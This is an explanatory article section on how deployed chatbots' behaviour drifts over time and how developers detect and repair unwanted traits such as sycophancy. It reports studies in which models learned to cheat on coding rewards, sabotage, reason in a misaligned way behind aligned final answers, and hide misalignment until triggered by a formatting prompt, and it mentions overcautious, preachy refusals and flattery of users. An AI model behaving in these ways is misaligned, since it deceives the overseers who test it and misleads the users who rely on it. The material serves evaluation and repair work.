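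Testing at more than two dates helps to narrow down when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT monthly and found changes separated by a stable period. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.1 in March 2023 to 48.2 in April, and the next notable change across the tests came between June and July. A tester can compare the dates of such changes with the provider's release notes.

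More recent studies cover more models. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) tracked moral values across released editions of 14 models and found changes, according to Kaplan. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three successive generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They ran 180 evaluations, using five trust-related benchmarks with three prompt templates each. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by clearly more than chance would explain. By contrast, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found mostly stable moral profiles on six platforms.

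These results do not show that unintended changes accumulate. Fan and colleagues' main measure is the average size of the changes regardless of direction, so a score that rises by five points and then falls by five counts the same as one that rises by five both times. The models compared are also separately released generations, and developers may have intended many of the differences between them.

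### Opposite results under one name

For unannounced changes, the more relevant evidence comes from tests of a single name at different times. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" from mid-August and early October 2025. In both tests another model, Kimi K2, played a user with manic or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, starting from the same 14 opening messages, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour. (OpenAI's GPT-5 endpoint without "chat" in its name is a different one, which probably explains how GPT-5 could lead Spiral-Bench that August.)

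Results for GPT-4o, the control, stayed about the same over the two months, so a change in the judge or the simulated user is unlikely to explain the change in GPT-5's results. The control can't rule out a new system prompt or a serving problem that affected only GPT-5.

An announced update would explain the reversal more simply than a secret change. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was updating GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to recognise distress and calm such conversations down. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that this reduced undesired responses in these situations by 65–80%. Since "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to the current version rather than a fixed one, the October tests probably reached the retrained model. If so, the reversal was real, but OpenAI had intended and announced it.

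A change is more surprising in a model with a dated name, which is supposed to stay fixed. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used the GPT-4o snapshot of 6 August 2024 as a judge. Another model tried 11 ways of approaching a task, such as working step by step, and used an approach more often after the judge had preferred its answer. Liu measured how strongly habits learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, on a scale where 0 means no effect and values above 0.5 count as strong. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May, but was exactly 0 in all eight runs of the same protocol in June. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

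Other details in the paper make a fault a more likely explanation. Both batches reached GPT-4o through api2d, a service that forwards requests. On 27 June, Liu used the same dated name through another service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned, with averages of 0.99 to 1.25. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks. The paper calls the DMXAPI runs an official replication in one place but says elsewhere that there was no official replication.

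The zeros are suspicious too. The model picks its approaches partly at random, so runs should differ slightly even when the judge has no preferences. A result of exactly zero suggests that the model's habits never changed, perhaps because the judge's replies were empty or unreadable. Results with other judges are also all-or-nothing. With one Qwen judge, 25 of 30 runs gave zero, and the overall average of 0.187 implies that the other five averaged about 1.1, roughly as strong as GPT-4o's effect in May. In a separate test, Liu discarded a GPT-4o result as a data artifact because its accuracy was zero.

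So Liu probably mistook a fault for a change in the model. Liu could have checked this easily by sending the same requests to api2d and directly to OpenAI on the same day.

Huang reports that one component of a pinned checkpoint's response bias halved in seven weeks, even though the model's identifier stayed the same. Huang did not find the cause.

### Telling the causes apart

Retraining is only one of several things that can change an assistant's answers, and each leaves somewhat different traces:

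| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| New weights | Does the change last for days and appear on every route to the model, while an older snapshot tested at the same time stays the same? |
| New system prompt | Does the change appear in the chat product but not through the API, where the tester supplies the system prompt? |
| Routing to another model | Do only some topics or conversations change, and does the product name a different model for them? |
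| Changed settings or a fault | Did the length of answers, the delay, or the number of errors and empty replies change too? |
| A changed judge | Do the saved old answers now get different grades? |
| Changed users | Do the answers to fixed prompts stay the same while real conversations look different? |

No single check is conclusive. For example, an API pointer may change on the same day as the chat product's system prompt, and a new model may also write shorter answers. But together the checks can rule out most of the possibilities on the list.

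The chat product and the API can also behave differently when neither has changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, although OpenAI offered the model name used in the API for evaluating ChatGPT's model. A tester who used the API first and the website later could easily mistake this difference for a change over time.

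OpenAI's release notes include examples of other causes. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and labelled the change a system prompt update. In autumn 2025 a router was sending sensitive parts of some conversations to a different model.

The notes also record that when OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, because users preferred faster answers, it unintentionally shortened the Extended setting as well. For 25 days, until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, users who chose Extended got less reasoning under the same model name and setting label. From outside, this would have looked much like a new model. It could even have looked like a changed disposition, since Kaplan's harmfully trained models behaved worse with reasoning switched off.

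Users also change. People may have complained about GPT-4 in 2023 because they noticed more of its flaws the more they used it, which Willison (2023) thought more likely than a real decline. Testing with fixed prompts removes this effect, but it also misses new kinds of requests on which the model may have become worse.

### What OpenAI discloses and how long old versions last

In 2023, Willison complained that OpenAI's platform changed every few months without documentation. OpenAI now publishes dated notes on many updates, including small ones, but they usually describe the intended improvement rather than how much the behaviour changed. In the entry for GPT-5.2 Instant of 10 February 2026, OpenAI promises a more measured tone and clearer advice but doesn't quantify either. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling the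 update "not a huge change" and reports that developers received it through the pointer "gpt-5.2-chat-latest".

Such notes help testers explain a change they have already found. They are weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because a provider can't announce a side effect it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's entry on the thinking times is dated 4 February, more than three weeks after the mistake.

Old versions leave ChatGPT quickly. The last row comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts OpenAI's notices:

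| Model | Notice | Removal from ChatGPT | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in July 2026, so it will have spent less than six months in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. Models can stay in the API longer, as GPT-4o did after it left ChatGPT. But if developers can reach a version only through a pointer, they lose access to it when the pointer moves.

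Testers can grade a model's saved answers again with a better judge and compare them with a new version's answers to the same prompts. But they can't ask new questions once the model is no longer available. An auditor who tested a 2025 version only for excessive praise can't find out later whether it also accepted false premises, or repeat a suspicious run to see whether a fault caused the result.

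This matters most for slow changes. In the earlier series, where false agreement rose over five rounds, comparing the last version directly with the first on 400 prompts gives a margin of error of 4.4 points. If each version becomes unavailable soon after its successor arrives, an outsider can run fresh tests only on neighbouring pairs and add up the five differences. The combined margin is then about 9.5 points, and if the outsider misses a single release, the total can't be calculated. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone who has kept a copy of the weights can run the first version alongside the latest.

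## Rolling back and repairing a released model

When a released model turns out to have a trait nobody wanted, the developer can change its system prompt, restore an earlier version, train the trait away, or remove what caused it and retrain. The faster remedies leave more of the problem in place:

| Remedy | Typical time | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes or hours | Answers, wherever the prompt is in use | Weights, training data and reward signals |
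| Earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | The weights in use | Traits the earlier version already had, and the data and rewards |
| Further fine-tuning | Days or weeks | The weights | The original cause, and behaviour in situations unlike the new examples |
| Removing the cause and retraining | Weeks or months | Data or rewards, and the weights trained on them | Causes nobody has found, and models already in training |

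### Changing the instructions

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt and began the rollback the next day. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but less powerful than post-training changes. They can still have large effects. In the tests described earlier, a single instruction removed most of GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy, though it also made the model colder.

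A prompt instruction changes a model's behavior only when it is included in the prompt. To suppress GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning creatures in Codex, OpenAI told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction appears twice in the prompt. The habit remained in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

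Removing a prompt can also reduce an unintended behavior. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in mid-March 2026, but rose again with GPT-5.5.

Developers can also adjust a model's activations while it answers, without changing the weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had raised the model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing its activations towards honesty lowered this to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The same adjustments raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, well above the original model's 56.3%, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the repair was complete.

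### Restoring an earlier version

A rollback removes everything the bad update added to the weights, including problems nobody has noticed. But the earlier version may have the same trait. GG, the March version of GPT-4o, did, and OpenAI kept it anyway because of its other improvements. The longer a trait has been growing, the more improvements a developer has to give up to remove it. In the earlier series, where false agreement rises from 5% to 19.1% in five rounds, going back one round still leaves it at 14.9%. To get below 7%, the developer has to go back to round 1 and lose four rounds of other improvements.

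A checkpoint saved partway through the bad update may be a better choice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models could learn to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early kept the skill without the broad misalignment. The gains and harms of an ordinary update may not separate as clearly, but testing the saved checkpoints takes much less compute than retraining.

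API customers can roll back to an old version of a model only if the provider offers it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI had still not given GG its planned dated name, and that it removed the pointer "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026. The latest fixed version of GPT-4o still dates from November 2024.

A rollback also leaves in place the data the developer collected while the bad version was in use. Suppose an assistant normally flatters users in 10% of its answers, and a bad update raises this to 40% for four days. Over 90 days of equal traffic, flattery makes up 11.3% of all answers, close to the usual 10%. But if the developer uses only the most recent 14 days, including those four, the share is 18.6%. If users also give flattering answers a thumbs-up twice as often as others, flattery makes up 31% of the liked answers in those 14 days, compared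 with 18% without the bad update. A developer who has stored the model version with each rating can leave out the data from the bad version. OpenAI did not say in its 2 May account whether it excluded ratings of the April version from later training.

### Training the trait away

Developers often repair deployed models with further training. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI updated how GPT-5 responds to people in distress, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. Results from the main experiments seem to conflict on how well such repairs work in general.

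In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made a GPT-4o model broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then repaired it by fine-tuning it on secure code for just 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score on 44 test prompts fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5%.

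After 180 steps of fine-tuning, some kinds of misbehaviour in a broader set of tests had not returned to their original level. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another subject mainly stop the misalignment from spreading, while examples from the same subject do more to reverse the original training.

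MacDiarmid and colleagues had less success in 2025, in the experiment mentioned earlier. Chat-style safety training fixed their model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. According to Kaplan's summary, the model had learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments and became misaligned on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. In 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, the model reasoned in a misaligned way but gave an aligned final answer, so a test that checked only final answers would miss these responses.

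Both results make sense if repair works best in situations that resemble the repair examples. Wang and colleagues' main test used chat questions, which MacDiarmid and colleagues' repaired model also handled well. The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found is more direct evidence. They trained GPT-4o models on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. The models then rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so about ten times as often, at 0.41%, when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. That rate is still much lower than the 22.3% under the same prompt for models trained on a single mixture with 20% insecure code.

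The way the models became misaligned may matter too. Wang and colleagues used a short run of supervised fine-tuning on one kind of example, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The experiments also used different tests, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt quick repairs. It reports on a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to repair the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of matched length, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. Developers should therefore match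 repair examples to the original examples in length and format before concluding that the content made the difference.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that alternated harmful training and repair for five rounds on a Llama 3.1 model. Repair with a general safety dataset lowered a score for unsafe behaviour from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, but the score later settled at about 0.77. Training on the harmful dataset with its preferences reversed worked best, but it did not simply undo the damage. The model also became slightly less useful over the five rounds.

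All these researchers misaligned their models on purpose, so their results are a better guide to how to test a repair than to how many examples removing sycophancy would take.

### Removing the cause

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to change its training methods as well as its prompts. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. GPT-5 was a new model, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

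A reward against sycophancy counteracts the cause without removing it. If other training signals still favour flattery, a later update that drops or dilutes this reward can make the model sycophantic again.

OpenAI removed the cause of the goblin problem, but too late for GPT-5.5. A developer who finds a faulty reward or dataset has to check every model already in training, as well as the one users complained about.

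Filtering may also miss part of the cause. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on records of AI agents using tools, where some of the records came from a model instructed to behave harmfully. The trained models still learned to be misaligned after the harmful actions were removed from the records. The tendency may lie in the wording or in the order of the tool calls, but the experiments did not establish which. When a whole set of answers comes from a suspect model, replacing the set is safer than deleting its worst examples.

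### When users want the old model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some users called GPT-4o's successors "cold," "robotic," and "soulless," according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many people also objected to having no choice. Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Neither study represents ChatGPT's users as a whole.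 The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and people who disliked GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates the model's appeal, because most users did not pay and could not choose it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that number is about 800,000 people.

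The campaign was still going in October, when one supporter asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Publishing the weights would let people keep the model, but OpenAI could never withdraw or repair their copies. GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

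A trait becomes harder to remove the longer it stays, because users grow attached. The April version lasted only a few days, but GPT-4o as a whole was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, long enough for people to build working habits and a shared history around it. In Wu's study, 63% of the posts that cited this kind of personal support or history also cited trust. Someone who relies on a model in this way may be unable to separate its useful qualities from its flattery, and may feel a loss when either is removed.

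Users complain about the repaired model and use it less, so a successful repair can look like a failed product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Users' attachment can then influence later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. After GPT-5.1 came out, other users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 warmer, with phrases such as "Good question". It said, in a notice quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. Because the tests compared the new personality only with its immediate predecessor,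 they could miss a slow return of sycophancy.

Some complaints point to overcorrection. In January 2026, OpenAI acknowledged unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". But a complaint that a model is cold can mean either that the repair removed useful warmth or that the user misses being agreed with. To tell these apart, a developer can score warmth separately from accuracy and include test prompts in which the user is right.

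### A checklist for one fictional update

Suppose a company releases version 8 of its assistant, and within two days users report that it praises reckless plans. The company's limit on how often the assistant may accept false premises is 10%.

1. Run versions 8, 7 and 1 side by side on the same 400 false premises. They accept 22%, 12% and 5%, so version 7 already has part of the problem.
2. Add an instruction against false agreement to the system prompt that afternoon. Version 8's rate falls to 15%, which is still too high. Check that the assistant still agrees with users who are right.
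3. Restore version 7 and keep the instruction, which brings its rate down to 9%. Version 5 would be more honest, but it handles medical emergencies badly. Warn API customers, whose own prompts lack the instruction, that they will get the 12% rate.
4. Set aside all ratings, conversations and training examples from version 8. Pause version 9, which is already training with the same reward signals.
5. Score pairs of agreeing and correcting answers with every reward signal. A new signal based on return visits favours agreement, and so does an older one based on thumbs-up clicks. Retraining version 8 without the new signal gives 12%, so that signal explains the jump from version 7 but not the earlier rise.
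6. Train a replacement from a checkpoint that predates both signals. Leave both out, and replace any fine-tuning answers that versions 6 to 8 wrote.
7. Compare the replacement with versions 7 and 1 in short chats, long conversations and tasks with tools, with reasoning on and off. Include prompts that resemble the suspect training data. It accepts 6% of false premises and still changes its mind when users bring good evidence.
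8. Tell users what will change and when, and keep the assistant's friendly tone. If some want version 7 back, offer it with the instruction for 60 days, but keep their ratings out of training, because people who choose the old version are likely to be the ones who enjoy its flattery.
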